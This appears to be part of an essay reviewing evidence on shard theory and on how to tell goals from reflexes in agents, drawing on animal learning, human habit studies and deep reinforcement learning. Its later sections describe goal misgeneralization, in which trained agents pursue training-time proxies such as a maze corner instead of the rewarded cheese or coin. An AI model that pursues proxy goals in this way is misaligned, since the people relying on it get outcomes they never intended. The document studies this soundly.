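Held-out likelihood is a standard measure of how much probability a model assigned to a result beforehand. To calculate it, researchers fit each model to part of the data, then multiply the probabilities it assigns to the actual outcomes in the held-out cases.

Suppose an agent faces ten new choices with two options each. A scheme that can explain any outcome afterwards makes no prediction in advance, so it spreads its probability evenly over the 1,024 possible sequences and gives the actual one (1/2)^10, about 0.001. A model that assigns 0.9 to each of its predictions and is right on nine gives the actual sequence 0.9^9 × 0.1, about 0.039, or roughly 40 times as much. Confident errors quickly reduce this advantage. If the model is right on only eight, it gives the sequence about four times as much probability as the scheme does, and if it is right on seven, it gives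 less.

Description length also accounts for the model's complexity by adding the bits needed to state the model to the bits needed to record the data with its help. An outcome with probability *P* takes −log₂ *P* bits, so the ten choices take 10 bits without a model and 4.7 bits with the one that was right on nine. That model is useful only if it can be stated in fewer than 5.3 bits. With a thousand choices and the same accuracy, the limit rises to about 530 bits. A long list of fragments with elaborate triggers can therefore be useful for an agent that researchers have observed thousands of times, but not for one they have observed ten times.

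These scores don't remove the ambiguity between goals and planning methods. An agent with three reflexes and no goal makes the same pushes as one whose goal is to follow those reflexes, so the two explanations have equal likelihoods and nearly equal description lengths. Scoring can only rank explanations that make different predictions, so the choice of held-out cases matters. If they closely resemble the old cases, a table of past behavior will predict them well and the comparison will reveal little.

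### Measures of agency and goal-directedness

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) used this kind of scoring to decide whether a system's behavior is better described by its reactions or by its goals. The idea comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who distinguished explaining a system mechanically from explaining it by beliefs and desires. In the paper, a "device" maps inputs directly to outputs, and an "agent" acts to maximize some function. The method starts with equal probability on the two types and updates on the observed behavior using Bayes' rule.

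The test compared two descriptions of a triangle that moves around a grid with walls and four colored balloons. The device description is a table that lists an action for each context. A context combines the kind of cell in front of the triangle with its last move, which gives 24 contexts and about 10^14 possible tables. In the agent description, the triangle has one of only four possible goals, one per balloon, and usually takes a shortest path to its goal but sometimes errs. The scores below are negative natural logarithms of the probability that each description gives to the triangle's path, so lower is better.

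| Path of the triangle | Device | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 |
| Turns whenever it meets a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 |
| Goes straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
| Reaches a balloon in 66 steps when 36 would do | 83.5 | 72.0 |
| Heads for one balloon, then changes to another | 64.5 | 92.1 with a fixed goal, 30.3 if the goal can change |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 |

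The straight path favors the agent description by odds of about 940 to 1. The path that switches balloons is more relevant to shard theory. A single fixed goal predicts it worse than a table of reactions does, but a sequence of goals predicts it far better than either. So an observer who compares only single-goal agents with reflexes could mistake an agent with several goals for a bundle of reflexes. The switching model makes goal changes rarer over time but doesn't specify what triggers them. A shard theorist would have to predict the triggers from the agent's training, and could score better by doing so.

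The measure compares the length of a system's goal-based and mechanical descriptions, and doesn't detect planning inside the system. Orseau and colleagues note that AlphaGo's policy network picks strong moves without searching ahead, yet "it wants to win" is much shorter than a list of its weights. For a thermostat, "keep the temperature near the setting" is about as long as "start heating if the temperature is below the setting." Pope and Turner guessed that most shards are optimizers only in the sense that a thermostat is, so this method might often be unable to classify them.

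MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, also build on Dennett, but their measure, maximum-entropy goal-directedness, depends on how well a particular utility function predicts behavior. They start with a utility function and consider agents of every level of competence at maximizing it. For each level, they choose the most random policy that achieves it, so as to assume as little as possible about the agent. For a single decision, these policies choose action *d* in situation *s* with probability

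π_β(*d* | *s*) = exp(β E[*U* | *d*, *s*]) / Σ_d′ exp(β E[*U* | *d*′, *s*]),

where E[*U* | *d*, *s*] is the expected utility of the action and β is the level of competence. At β = 0 the choice is random, and as β grows the best action becomes nearly certain. The score is the average logarithm of the probability that the best-fitting β gives to the agent's actions, minus the same average for random guessing.

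In one example, a mouse smells cheese on the left or the right and moves toward it 80 percent of the time. The best-fitting policy also moves toward it 80 percent of the time, which gives an average log probability of −0.50. Random guessing gives −0.69, so the mouse scores 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one two-way choice. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because the measure allows negative values of β.

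When the utility function is unknown, MacDermott and colleagues search a class of utility functions for the one with the highest score. They tested this in a small grid world with a cliff, wind and a goal square. As they made the agent's actions more random, its score fell toward zero. When they enlarged the goal area from one square to as many as four, the score for the true reward function fell because more policies would reach the goal by luck, but the score for the best-fitting utility function stayed high. The agent was heading for the nearest goal squares, so a narrower goal explained its behavior better than the true reward function did.

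The result depends heavily on which variables the utility function may include. If it may include the agent's own actions, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score, as in the spinning robot example. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by defining utility only over other variables, such as the agent's position.

The choice of variables also affects whether context-dependent behavior looks like one goal. A mouse with cheese on one side and water on the other might always go to the cheese in bright light and to the water in the dark. If light and dark are equally common, a utility function that refers only to what the mouse gets scores zero, because the mouse takes cheese half the time. If the function may also refer to the light, it scores 0.69. The behavior is the same in both cases, so the person who chooses the variables determines whether the mouse has one complicated goal or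 two simple ones that depend on context. A fair comparison would fix the variables in advance and count the light as part of the description for both accounts.

MacDermott and colleagues point out two further limits. A low score may only mean that nobody measured the relevant variable, and two nearly identical policies can get very different scores if one early difference leads them into different situations. They suggest that a true goal should keep predicting behavior when the situation changes and a spurious one should not, but they leave that test to future work.

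### When the goal is known but the beliefs are not

Even a perfectly rational agent with a known goal can be unpredictable in new situations, because its choices also depend on its world model. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) assume that an agent maximizes a utility the observer can measure and correctly predicts the effects of its decisions in the environment where it was observed. They ask which decisions the observer can rule out in a different environment.

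Their example is a medical AI that chooses between treatments A and B. Patients belong to five equally common types that nobody can observe. Two types naturally have one level of blood pressure, and the other three have another. The data show how patients respond to each treatment at their natural blood pressure. The AI then has to treat patients who also take a second drug, which sets everyone's blood pressure to the level that only the first two types had before. Nobody has seen how the other three types respond to A or B at that level.

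Bellot and colleagues construct two world models that agree on all the existing data. In one, treatment A now works for 80 percent of patients and B for 20 percent. In the other, A works for 40 percent and B for 80 percent. An AI with the first model would choose A and one with the second would choose B, but past behavior can't reveal which model the AI has.

Sometimes the data are enough to predict the agent's choice. Suppose 90 percent of patients already had the new blood pressure before the change, and A had always worked for them while B never had. After the change, A would work for at least 90 percent of patients and B for at most 10 percent, so no world model that fits the data would favor B. Bellot and colleagues give an exact condition for ruling out decisions in this way when the change fixes a variable at a known value. Watching the agent in more environments narrows the possibilities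 further. But if the agent knows only that something has changed, not how, the observer can't rule out any decision. The same is true if the agent pursues a proxy for the measured utility and the observer knows nothing about how the two are related.

A surprising choice in a new situation is weak evidence about the structure of an agent's values. An agent that ignores a coin might not care about coins, or it might have a single goal of getting coins and a false belief about where they are. Researchers can reduce this ambiguity by separately testing what the agent knows, or by changing the situation so that the agent has little doubt about the consequences of its actions.

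### Where the predictions differ

The pushing agent allows a clean test of this kind. Suppose effort now costs three times as much, perhaps because the agent has to move through mud, and that the agent can tell. The total cost becomes

(*x* + *u*)² + 3*u*²,

which is lowest when 2(*x* + *u*) + 6*u* = 0, or *u* = −*x*/4. An optimizer that recomputes its plan switches to covering a quarter of the distance, while a reflex agent with the old rules keeps covering half. At *x* = 1, they push by −0.25 and −0.5. Ten starting positions between −2 and 2 would give ten two-way choices to score, even though the agents had behaved identically before.

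The test shows whether the agent recomputes, not where its rules came from. A controller that stores optimal pushes in advance would fail it, as the reflex agent would. Shard theory by itself doesn't predict either result. A shard that influences a planner should respond to the mud, but a reflex-like subshard should not. A shard theorist would therefore have to say beforehand which kind had formed.

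Tests of how contexts combine need similar care. In the example of the baby, the juice and the friendly adult, suppose doing nothing scores zero. The baby reaches for the juice 88 percent of the time when only the juice is present, and turns to the adult 73 percent of the time when only the adult is present. From these two figures alone, the additive formula predicts how often she will choose the juice when both are present. This prediction is testable, but a single utility maximizer that values juice at 2 and company at 1, and chooses with some randomness, would make the same choices.

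A cue that changes no outcome could distinguish the accounts. If the baby's past rewards for juice mostly came in the kitchen, the juice shard should be stronger there, even when the baby can see that the same juice is equally easy to reach elsewhere. If the baby instead has a single fixed utility function over outcomes, the room should make no difference.

The table below applies this reasoning to four kinds of test. An outcome can lose its value, as when researchers let an animal eat its fill before offering it more food. The entries follow from the simplest version of each account. A supporter could modify most entries, but only before seeing the results.

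| Account | An outcome loses value | Contexts combine | A component is removed | Training history differs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational agent | Pursuit stops everywhere as soon as the agent knows | One consistent trade-off; cues matter only as information about outcomes | Skill declines or the goal changes across many situations | No difference if the learned utility function and beliefs are the same |
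| Subagents | Parts that wanted the outcome stop pushing for it; others may still block change | Bargaining or deadlock, often in favor of the current state | One party's aims and vetoes disappear, and the others gain influence | Different members or bargaining power, if the parts are learned |
| Learning and steering | Planned pursuit falls quickly; habits fade with new experience | Learned plans compete, and strong inborn drives can override them | Loss of the learner removes skills but spares inborn reactions; loss of the guide removes drives | Different skills, habits and explicit goals, but similar basic drives |
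| Bag of heuristics | Behavior continues until retraining | Whichever rules fit the cues take effect, even if the result serves no purpose | One behavior disappears in the situations that triggered it | Different rules, with poor results far from the training situations |
| Shard theory | Planned pursuit falls, but reflex-like parts persist in their usual contexts | Active influences add up, and cues tied to past reward shift the choice even if outcomes stay the same | One outcome loses its pull and the others keep theirs | Different values, which follow from what was reinforced and where |

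## Tests from animal and human behavior

A rat that presses a lever for food might be reacting to the lever because food has followed before, or it might expect food and want it. As long as the rat still wants the food, both explanations predict the same behavior. Psychology's standard test for telling them apart is outcome devaluation, in which experimenters lower the food's value to the rat and measure whether its pressing changes.

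The experimenter trains a hungry rat to press a lever for pellets. Then, in most versions, the experimenter lets the rat eat some pellets away from the lever and makes it dislike them by injecting it with lithium chloride, which makes it sick. The rat then gets the lever back, but pressing no longer delivers anything. If pellets still arrived, the rat could learn to press less because pressing now produced food it disliked. Without them, it will press less only if it connects the lever with the pellets and the pellets with its new dislike. Psychologists call the pressing goal-directed if it decreases, and a habit if the rat presses as much as before for food it would now refuse.

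Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, gave hungry rats two foods, one earned by pressing a lever and one delivered whether or not they pressed. They then used sickness to create an aversion to the earned food in some rats and to the free food in the others. The rats that disliked the earned food pressed less. The aversions were equally strong in both groups, so sickness alone can't explain the difference. If the rats' behavior came from a bag of heuristics, in which reward had only strengthened the reaction to the lever, both groups should have pressed equally.

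Later experiments also gave evidence against the rational-agent model. Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005), in *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*, trained thirsty rats to perform two actions in sequence for sugar water, such as pulling a chain and then pressing a lever. One group became sick right after drinking the sugar water, and the other became sick six hours later, too late to form an aversion to it. In the test, the rats with the aversion performed the second action less than the other rats did, but performed the first action just as much. In another experiment, tasting the sugar water again after the sickness reduced the first action and left the second unchanged.

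On the simplest rational-agent model, a rat that knows the sugar water is bad should give up the whole sequence. If it didn't know until it tasted the drink again, it had no reason to cut back on the second action. Balleine and colleagues conclude that the drink's value affects the two actions through different processes. The groups in the first experiment had only eight rats each. Robert Rescorla had also found that a single bout of sickness could reduce lever pressing without a second taste, though his rats didn't have to push open a panel after pressing, so the lever was closer to the food in the sequence.

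### Habits and their contexts

Rats that have practiced long enough often keep pressing after devaluation. Bouton (2021) argues in *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior* that the number of rewards only partly explains this. When rats can press freely throughout a session, about 360 rewarded presses can produce a habit. But rats that could earn food only during a 30-second tone, and got some in only half of the tones, were still goal-directed after about 1,054 rewarded presses. Rats that earned food in every tone did form a habit. Bouton suggests that animals stop attending to what they are doing once the reward becomes predictable.

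These habits also depend on where the rat is. In one experiment, rats practiced briefly in one box and then extensively in another that looked, smelled and felt different. After the experimenters made the pellets unwanted in both boxes, the rats kept pressing in the second box but pressed less in the first. In a further experiment, rats also pressed less in a third box where they had never practiced. An unexpected meal of a different food just before the test could also make a habit goal-directed again. Bouton infers that practice adds an association between situation and response, and that this association suppresses the original knowledge of the outcome in that context without erasing it.

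A habit can include quite specific reactions. In *Stimulus control of habits*, rats with two levers pressed the correct lever for each cue, but devaluing the food pellets did not reduce their pressing. When pellets started arriving again, the rats that had acquired an aversion to them pressed less, so they did dislike the food.

Shard theory fits this pattern well, since under it planned pursuit should fall while reflex-like parts persist in their usual contexts. But this hardly counts as a successful prediction, because psychologists had documented habits decades earlier, and the learning-and-steering model also allows for both habits and plans. The results from the boxes also don't show that the rat's values come in pieces. The habit and the goal-directed action had both produced the same pellets, and differed in whether the rat took the pellets' current value into account. Goal-directed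 control carried over to new boxes more readily than the habit did, so in this case the part that responded to value depended less on context.

### Does overtraining produce habits in people?

In 2009, Elizabeth Tricomi and colleagues seemed to find the same effect of practice in people. Their 31 participants lay in a brain scanner and pressed keys for two snacks, each signaled by a different abstract picture. They then ate one of the snacks until they no longer wanted it. Participants who had trained for one day pressed less for that snack afterward, while those who had trained for three days kept pressing.

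*Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) reports five failed attempts to produce habits through extra training. In the second of two attempts that used Tricomi's task, participants with one day of training pressed about 2,100 times on average and those with three days about 11,400 times, yet both groups reduced their pressing for the unwanted snack to a similar degree. On a faster test, participants told to respond only for the snack they preferred averaged about 22 presses for it and fewer than 3 for the other, over 27 showings of each picture.

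Two later replications, one at several sites and one in a scanner, also found no effect of training length. But most participants in both groups hardly adjusted their pressing, and the researchers suggested that the task created habits so readily that one day of training was enough. In *The evaluation of devaluation*, Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026) proposed that these participants still wanted the snack. Someone who is full may press for food to eat later, or because they are bored.

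To test this, Vázquez-Millán and colleagues replaced the snacks with money and devalued one outcome by making it cost the students money. Among 107 students, training length again made no difference, and habit-like pressing was much rarer than with snacks. It was more common among students who had misunderstood the new rule. Their reanalysis of the two replications found that habit-like pressing there also depended on how well the devaluation had worked. The supposed habits were probably, at least in part, ordinary pursuit of a goal that the experimenters wrongly thought they had removed.

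Other methods have given mixed results. Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues (2025), in *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans*, examined psychology's other standard test, in which responding starts to prevent the reward, and it also failed to detect habits. *Investigating habits in humans with a symmetrical outcome-revaluation task* also found that repetition had no effect on habitual responses, and mentions that even the rat result doesn't always replicate. However, *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans* presents a method that does produce habits, and attributes earlier failures partly to short, concentrated training in settings unlike daily life.

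Habits also show up in people's fastest responses. In *Naturally disengaging control to reveal habits*, Oh and Collins (2025) had people learn which keys moved a figure through a maze, for either 200 or 600 trials. In a second context, marked by the figure's color, two of the keys swapped roles. The test mixed both contexts and let participants correct themselves within three seconds. Roughly half a second to a second and a half into a response, the group with more training was more biased toward the heavily practiced keys. By the last second, the difference had largely disappeared.

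This looks like a learned influence that pushes toward a response before a planner overrules it, much as shard theory describes. But it pushed toward a keypress, with no sign that it was directed at any outcome. The failures with slower tests may mean only that people are good at overruling habits. De Wit and colleagues point out that devaluation can't separate a strong habit from weak goal-directed control, because a person keeps responding in either case.

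### Habits that look like planning

In 2011, Nathaniel Daw and colleagues introduced the two-step task, which was meant to measure both kinds of control in one experiment. A participant chooses between two symbols. The left one leads to screen A 70 percent of the time and to screen B otherwise, and the right one does the reverse. On either screen, the participant chooses again and may win money. The chances of winning drift slowly over the session.

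Rare transitions help distinguish two kinds of learner. Suppose someone chooses left, reaches B through a rare transition, and wins. A learner that just repeats rewarded choices (a "model-free" learner) will tend to choose left again. A planner that knows how the symbols lead to the screens (a "model-based" learner) will tend to choose right, because right is more likely to lead to B. Daw and colleagues found that people's choices showed a mixture of the two patterns.

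In 2015, Thomas Akam, Rui Costa and Peter Dayan showed that a sophisticated habit can look like planning. Suppose a learner treats the result of the last trial as a cue and learns four fixed reactions: go left after a win on A or a loss on B, and go right after a loss on A or a win on B. The table shows what each kind of learner tends to do after choosing left.

| What happened after choosing left | Repeats rewarded choices | Plans | Follows the four reactions |
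|---|---|---|---|
| Reached A and won | Left | Left | Left |
| Reached A and lost | Right | Right | Right |
| Reached B and won | Left | Right | Right |
| Reached B and lost | Right | Left | Left |

The last two columns are identical, although the learner with four reactions never predicts where a symbol leads. Ordinary reinforcement can teach it these reactions if the better screen stays better for long enough, and an animal that performs thousands of trials has plenty of time to learn them. As with the controllers that look up stored solutions, good behavior on the familiar task doesn't show whether the agent is still computing anything. If the experimenter swapped where the symbols lead and told the participant, a planner could adjust at once, but the four reactions would send the learner to the wrong screen most of the time.

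The two-step task is also a poor measure of habit. De Wit and colleagues describe three studies that compared people's scores on the task with their performance on devaluation tests. People with higher planning scores adjusted better to devaluation, but model-free scores were unrelated to how well people adjusted. Fitting planning and model-free scores to an agent's choices is therefore not enough to show that it has a "planning part" and a "habit part".

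### Mice that switch strategies

Devaluation and the two-step task test what controls a choice. In 2022, Zoe Ashwood and colleagues tested more directly whether behavior divides into discrete states, by analyzing choices by mice and people in perceptual tasks. The main data came from 37 mice that saw a striped pattern, sometimes very faint, on the left or right and turned a wheel to report the side.

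Trained mice make some errors even when the pattern is easy to see. The traditional explanation is that a mouse follows one constant strategy but lapses now and then, with each lapse independent of the last. Ashwood and colleagues compared this with a hidden Markov model, in which the mouse is always in one of several unobserved states, each with its own decision rule. In state *k*, the probability of choosing right is

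P(right | **x**, *k*) = 1 / (1 + exp(−**w**_*k* · **x**)),

where **x** lists the inputs to the decision, such as the strength of the pattern and the previous choice, and the weights **w**_*k* say how much each one counts in that state. The model also has a probability of moving from each state to every other. The lapse model is a special case, in which the chance of a lapse is the same whatever state the mouse was in on the previous trial. The comparison therefore tests whether errors come in runs.

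The model with three states predicted held-out sessions better than the lapse model did. Adding more states improved the predictions somewhat, but Ashwood and colleagues concentrated on three because they were easier to interpret. In the "engaged" state, the mouse relied heavily on the pattern. In the other two, it favored the left or the right and made more errors. A state typically lasted for tens to hundreds of trials, and a mouse often switched several times in a session.

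This is better evidence for real divisions in behavior than a list of fragments would be, because the model has few states and could have done worse in the comparison. Other methods also provide some support. *Diurnal rhythms of choice* applied a different switching model to rats and found similar states. In the two rats examined closely, the states differed mainly in how strongly the stimulus affected choice. *Identifying the factors governing internal state switches during nonstationary sensory decision-making* cites evidence that mice rely on distinct neural circuits in different states.

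But the states may not be shards. An animal can switch states without an outside cue, even when the pattern on the screen stays the same. *Decision-making dynamics are predicted by arousal and uninstructed movements* links the states of mice in hearing and vision tasks to how alert the animals are and how they move. Pope and Turner's definition of context includes signals inside the brain, so arousal could count as context. A shard theorist would then have to measure arousal separately, because a state inferred from the animal's choices can't independently explain them.

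The states also don't seem to favor different outcomes. A mouse that keeps turning the wheel left may be tired or less thirsty, and water may still be the only outcome it wants. The result is evidence against a rational-agent model with one constant strategy and random errors, but a single utility function that includes effort and thirst could also produce switches between states.

### Genes and learned values

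Shard theory also claims that people learn their values, starting from crude rewards that the genome specifies. Some evidence from animals suggests that these rewards don't act as a single score. *Reinforcement Learning and its Connections with Neuroscience and Psychology* (Subramanian, Chitlangia and Baths, 2020) describes songbirds that learned to avoid places where a strobe light flashed but didn't change their songs in response to it. Bursts of noise changed their songs but not where they went. Anyone trying to infer a bird's utility function from its reward would therefore first have to choose which reward to use. These findings are consistent with both shard theory, which already assumes several reward circuits, and the learning-and-steering model.

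Geoffrey Miller, an evolutionary psychologist, objected in 2022 that shard theory gives genes too small a role. He cited evidence of heritability, the share of variation in a trait within a population that is due to genetic differences. In a 2015 analysis of twin studies covering 17,804 traits and more than 14 million pairs of twins, average heritability was 0.49, and the family people grew up in typically made little difference. Political values are about 40 percent heritable, and moral and religious values are heritable too.

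For many traits, the influence of genes grows with age. The heritability of intelligence, for example, rises from about 20 percent in infancy to about 80 percent in adulthood. Miller argued that if genes only set up a few reward circuits before birth, their influence should instead fade as experience accumulates. Miller also cited brain-imaging studies in which genes affected wiring throughout the cortex, which seems to conflict with Pope and Turner's assumption that most of this wiring starts out random.

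Turner had replied to a similar objection that mathematical ability is heritable, but the genome probably doesn't encode mathematics, because our ancestors had little use for it. Genes could instead affect how fast or how well certain brain regions learn, or the rough initial connections between neurons, and those regions may later be used for mathematics. Turner expected heritable biases to have similar explanations.

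Likewise, if one baby's genes make its sugar circuit respond more strongly than another's, the first may acquire a stronger juice shard. A liking for juice would then be heritable, although neither baby inherited it directly. Heritability could also grow with age, because people who find different things rewarding seek out different experiences.

Turner's reply shows that heritability doesn't refute shard theory, but it also makes the theory harder to test. If learning parameters can explain a heritable trait as specific as a political attitude, they can probably explain almost any pattern of inheritance. The weak effect of the family is harder for the theory to explain, because children who grow up together share many of the rewards and punishments that are supposed to shape their values. A shard theorist can answer that siblings also have many experiences they don't share, but would have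 to say which of these matter. The dispute is mostly about how much the inborn part of the brain specifies, which is also where shard theory and Byrnes disagree. It has little bearing on whether the values people end up with are separate pieces.

Miller also doubted a commenter's claim that shard theory explains why people don't hack their own reward systems. The commenter meant literal wires in the brain, which many people know about but nobody seems to have had implanted for fun. Miller meant more broadly the ways people trigger their rewards through the ordinary senses, and pointed out that billions of people spend hours a day on social media, television and video games. Miller thought a theory of human values should explain both this behavior and people's resistance to it, including why some become addicted to fentanyl and others don't. These examples don't contradict Pope and Turner's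 prediction about the wire. Pope and Turner allow some shards to form around pleasure itself, but they give no way to tell in advance who will acquire a strong one.

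## How trained game agents behave in new situations

Unlike researchers in the animal studies, experimenters who study trained networks know exactly what earned reward during training, and they can test the same network in thousands of new situations without it learning from the tests.

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, separated two goals that had coincided throughout training. In one of their games, a mouse earns reward only by reaching a piece of cheese in a maze. Every maze has a different layout, but in training the cheese was always in the top-right corner, so going to the cheese and going to that corner earned the same reward. When they later put the cheese in random places, the mouse still found its way through unfamiliar mazes, but it went to the top-right corner and ignored the cheese.

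Their other games gave similar results. In CoinRun, the agent ran to the right-hand end of the level, where the coin had always been during training, and usually skipped coins placed elsewhere. In another game, the agent earned reward only for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. Keys were scarce in training. When they were plentiful, the agent went out of its way to collect all of them before opening the last chest, and it sometimes spent the rest of the game trying to reach the pictures of keys in its inventory display.

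It is not always clear which goal such an agent has learned. The CoinRun network has two outputs, an "actor" that chooses moves and a "critic" that estimates future reward and guides the actor's training. The critic gave its highest estimates when the agent stood at the end wall, whether or not a coin was there. When Langosco and colleagues made that wall permeable, the agent kept moving right and passed through it all 114 times it got there. Training on the same rewards had produced a critic that valued being at the wall and an actor that moved right, so anyone who wants to read a single utility function off this network has to choose between the two.

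More varied training makes the intended goal more likely. Langosco and colleagues trained more maze networks with the cheese placed at random within square areas of different sizes in the top-right corner. The larger the area, the more often the mouse reached cheese placed anywhere in the maze, but it was still somewhat drawn to the corner until the area was quite large. When the area was only one or two squares wide, the networks didn't pursue cheese outside the top-right 5-by-5 region at all. Turner found a few runs in which the mouse missed the cheese even after training with an area 15 squares wide, in mazes at most 25 squares wide. Agents in CoinRun needed less variety. Placing the coin at random in just 2 percent of training levels greatly improved the results, and *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) describes an agent that trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level and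 then collected them anywhere.

### What predicts the mouse's choice

The network trained with a 5-by-5 area is the most useful for testing shard theory because it goes to the cheese in some mazes and not in others. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) examines whether features of the maze predict whether the network will go to the cheese. Peli Grietzer and Alex Turner, who worked on that paper, also published a longer account of the statistics.

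They ran the network in 10,000 random mazes and kept the 5,239 in which the mouse had to choose between the cheese and the corner. In these mazes, the cheese lay outside the 5-by-5 area, and the route to the cheese split off from the route to the corner at a point they called the decision square. The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4 percent of these mazes, so always guessing "cheese" would be right that often.

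Grietzer and Turner then fitted logistic regressions, which turn a weighted sum of maze features into a probability of reaching the cheese. They fitted each one to 80 percent of the mazes and tested it on the rest. Six of the eleven features, used alone, predicted the outcome better than the constant guess, and the weights of three of these kept the same sign when combined with the others. A regression with only those three features was right 82.4 percent of the time. All three features are distances, and the mouse was more likely to reach the cheese when they were shorter.

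| Distance | Accuracy with this distance alone | Accuracy with only the other two |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese to top-right corner, in a straight line | 77.3% | 75.9% |
| Decision square to cheese, in steps along the path | 75.4% | 81.9% |
| Decision square to cheese, in a straight line | 76.1% | 81.7% |

The mouse therefore doesn't choose at random, and it doesn't always pursue the same destination. Mini and colleagues conclude that the network has several goals that depend on context. This goes somewhat further than the regression supports, because a single utility function can also produce choices that depend on distance. The regression also predicts only whether the mouse reaches the cheese, so mazes where it reached neither the cheese nor the corner count the same as trips to the corner.

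The last two distances in the table are hard to tell apart, because cheese that is many steps away is usually also far away in a straight line. Their correlation is 0.886. When two predictors overlap this much, the regression can shift weight from one to the other with little loss of accuracy. The usual measure of the problem is the variance inflation factor, which for two predictors with correlation *r* is

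1 / (1 − *r*²) = 1 / (1 − 0.785) ≈ 4.65.

The variance of each coefficient is thus more than four and a half times what it would be if the distances were unrelated. Statisticians often treat a factor above 4 as a warning.

Grietzer and Turner had other evidence that the number of steps matters. They edited mazes by hand to lengthen the path to the cheese while keeping the straight-line distances the same, and the mouse became less likely to make its first move toward the cheese. Looking at the first move rules out the explanation that a longer path only gives the mouse more chances to get lost. If every step carried a 1 percent chance of losing the way for good, a mouse that always pursued the cheese would reach it 82 percent of the time from 20 steps away, but only 67 percent of the time from 40.

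The evidence that the straight-line distance to the cheese matters is weaker. Mazes that change only this distance are harder to make, and the results from the few that Grietzer and Turner tried were hard to interpret. When they repeated the regression on a second batch of 10,000 runs, leaving this distance out did not reduce its accuracy. They called their evidence for it weak, and Turner regretted having made it a headline result earlier. Mini and colleagues wrote more confidently that nearness to the cheese on the screen activates the pursuit of it. But when they checked 13 networks, trained with areas from 3 to 15 squares wide, the coefficient for this distance was zero or had the wrong sign in four, while the coefficients for the other two distances had the expected sign in all 13.

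### Steps and straight lines

The straight-line distances matter because they might distinguish shard theory from a simple version of the rational-agent model. Suppose the mouse gives the cheese and the corner fixed values, and discounts each by a constant factor for every step it takes to get there. Say the cheese is worth 10, the corner is worth 8, and the factor is 0.95. The corner is 16 steps from the decision square in each of these mazes:

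| Maze | Steps to cheese | Straight-line distance to cheese | Discounted value of cheese | Discounted value of corner | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 4 | 10 × 0.95²⁰ = 3.58 | 8 × 0.95¹⁶ = 3.52 | Cheese |
| B | 20 | 16 | 3.58 | 3.52 | Cheese |
| C | 30 | 4 | 10 × 0.95³⁰ = 2.15 | 3.52 | Corner |

In this model, ten more steps change the mouse's choice, but making the straight-line distance four times as long does not, because the mouse has to walk around the walls. Even if the mouse chose with some randomness, it would be equally likely to choose the cheese in mazes A and B. So if straight-line distance still had an effect after accounting for steps, that would rule out this model. Langosco and colleagues also trained their networks with a much milder discount of 0.999, under which 40 extra steps reduce a reward by only 4 percent. An agent with that discount would hardly respond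 to steps unless it valued the two destinations almost equally.

The effect of the distance from the cheese to the corner can support this argument alone, but the effect of the straight-line distance to the cheese is too uncertain to do so. When the number of steps to the cheese is held fixed, cheese farther from the corner tends to mean a longer walk from the decision square to the corner. A discounting mouse should then choose the cheese more often, but this mouse chose it less often.

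However, one result that Grietzer and Turner set aside fits the discounting model fairly well. The mazes have no loops, so the only path from the cheese to the corner runs through the decision square, and its length is the sum of the steps from that square to each. When they added this length to the three distances in the regression, accuracy rose to 84.1 percent, and the coefficient on the length was positive. Since the regression already included the steps to the cheese, this means the mouse chose the cheese more often when the corner was a longer walk away. Grietzer and Turner advised against interpreting the coefficient because the same variable had the opposite sign when used alone. But an agent that compares the two walks would produce this pattern, so the mouse may be weighing the length of each walk as well as responding to where the cheese is.

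Grietzer and Turner also proposed a utility function that might explain their two strongest effects without any shards. The mouse gets value each turn for being near the top-right corner, plus a constant bonus each turn it is on the cheese's square. It discounts future value and acts as if the game continues after it reaches the cheese. Suppose that being *r* squares from the corner is worth 1/(1 + *r*) per turn and the cheese adds 0.8. A mouse that settles in the corner gets 1 per turn. If the cheese is 3 squares from the corner, settling there gives 0.25 + 0.8 = 1.05 per turn, so the mouse goes to the cheese. If the cheese is 9 squares away, settling there gives 0.1 + 0.8 = 0.9, so the mouse goes to the corner. A longer path to the cheese also lowers the value of going there, because the bonus starts later.

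Grietzer and Turner doubted that such a function would predict the mouse's choices well in detail. They thought it deserved a fair test but didn't run one, so the regressions rule out only the simplest utility functions. Part of their case for shards is that they offer a simpler explanation. They expect any accurate utility function to need an odd mixture of distances, which a shard theorist can explain by the mouse's training. Moves toward cheese had earned reward when the cheese was close by and near the corner, so the cheese should influence the mouse most in mazes that resemble those. This explanation fits the pattern, but Grietzer and Turner arrived at it after watching videos of the mouse.

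The researchers also suspected, without proof, that the mouse's priorities shift as it moves through a maze. Discounting alone could explain a mouse that prefers the corner from one square and the cheese from another, since it would favor whichever was close enough. Stronger evidence would be a mouse that chose the corner, walked partway there, and then turned back for cheese it could see all along. A mouse with fixed values and a constant discount wouldn't turn back, because every step toward the corner makes the corner more attractive relative to the cheese behind it. The regressions can't test this because they use only one choice per maze.

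### How far the cheese's pull reaches

A later experiment on the same network removed the maze walls and recorded which way the mouse would move from every square. Without cheese, the mouse headed for the top-right corner only when it was near an edge or another corner. In the middle, its moves had no clear direction. Adding cheese changed its moves sharply in the surrounding squares and hardly at all farther away, which fits the idea that the cheese's influence switches on in certain contexts. The lack of direction in the middle makes it harder to say that the mouse otherwise pursues the corner, because a mouse with that goal should know which way to go from there. But training mazes always had walls, so the mouse may have lacked direction because the open room was unfamiliar.

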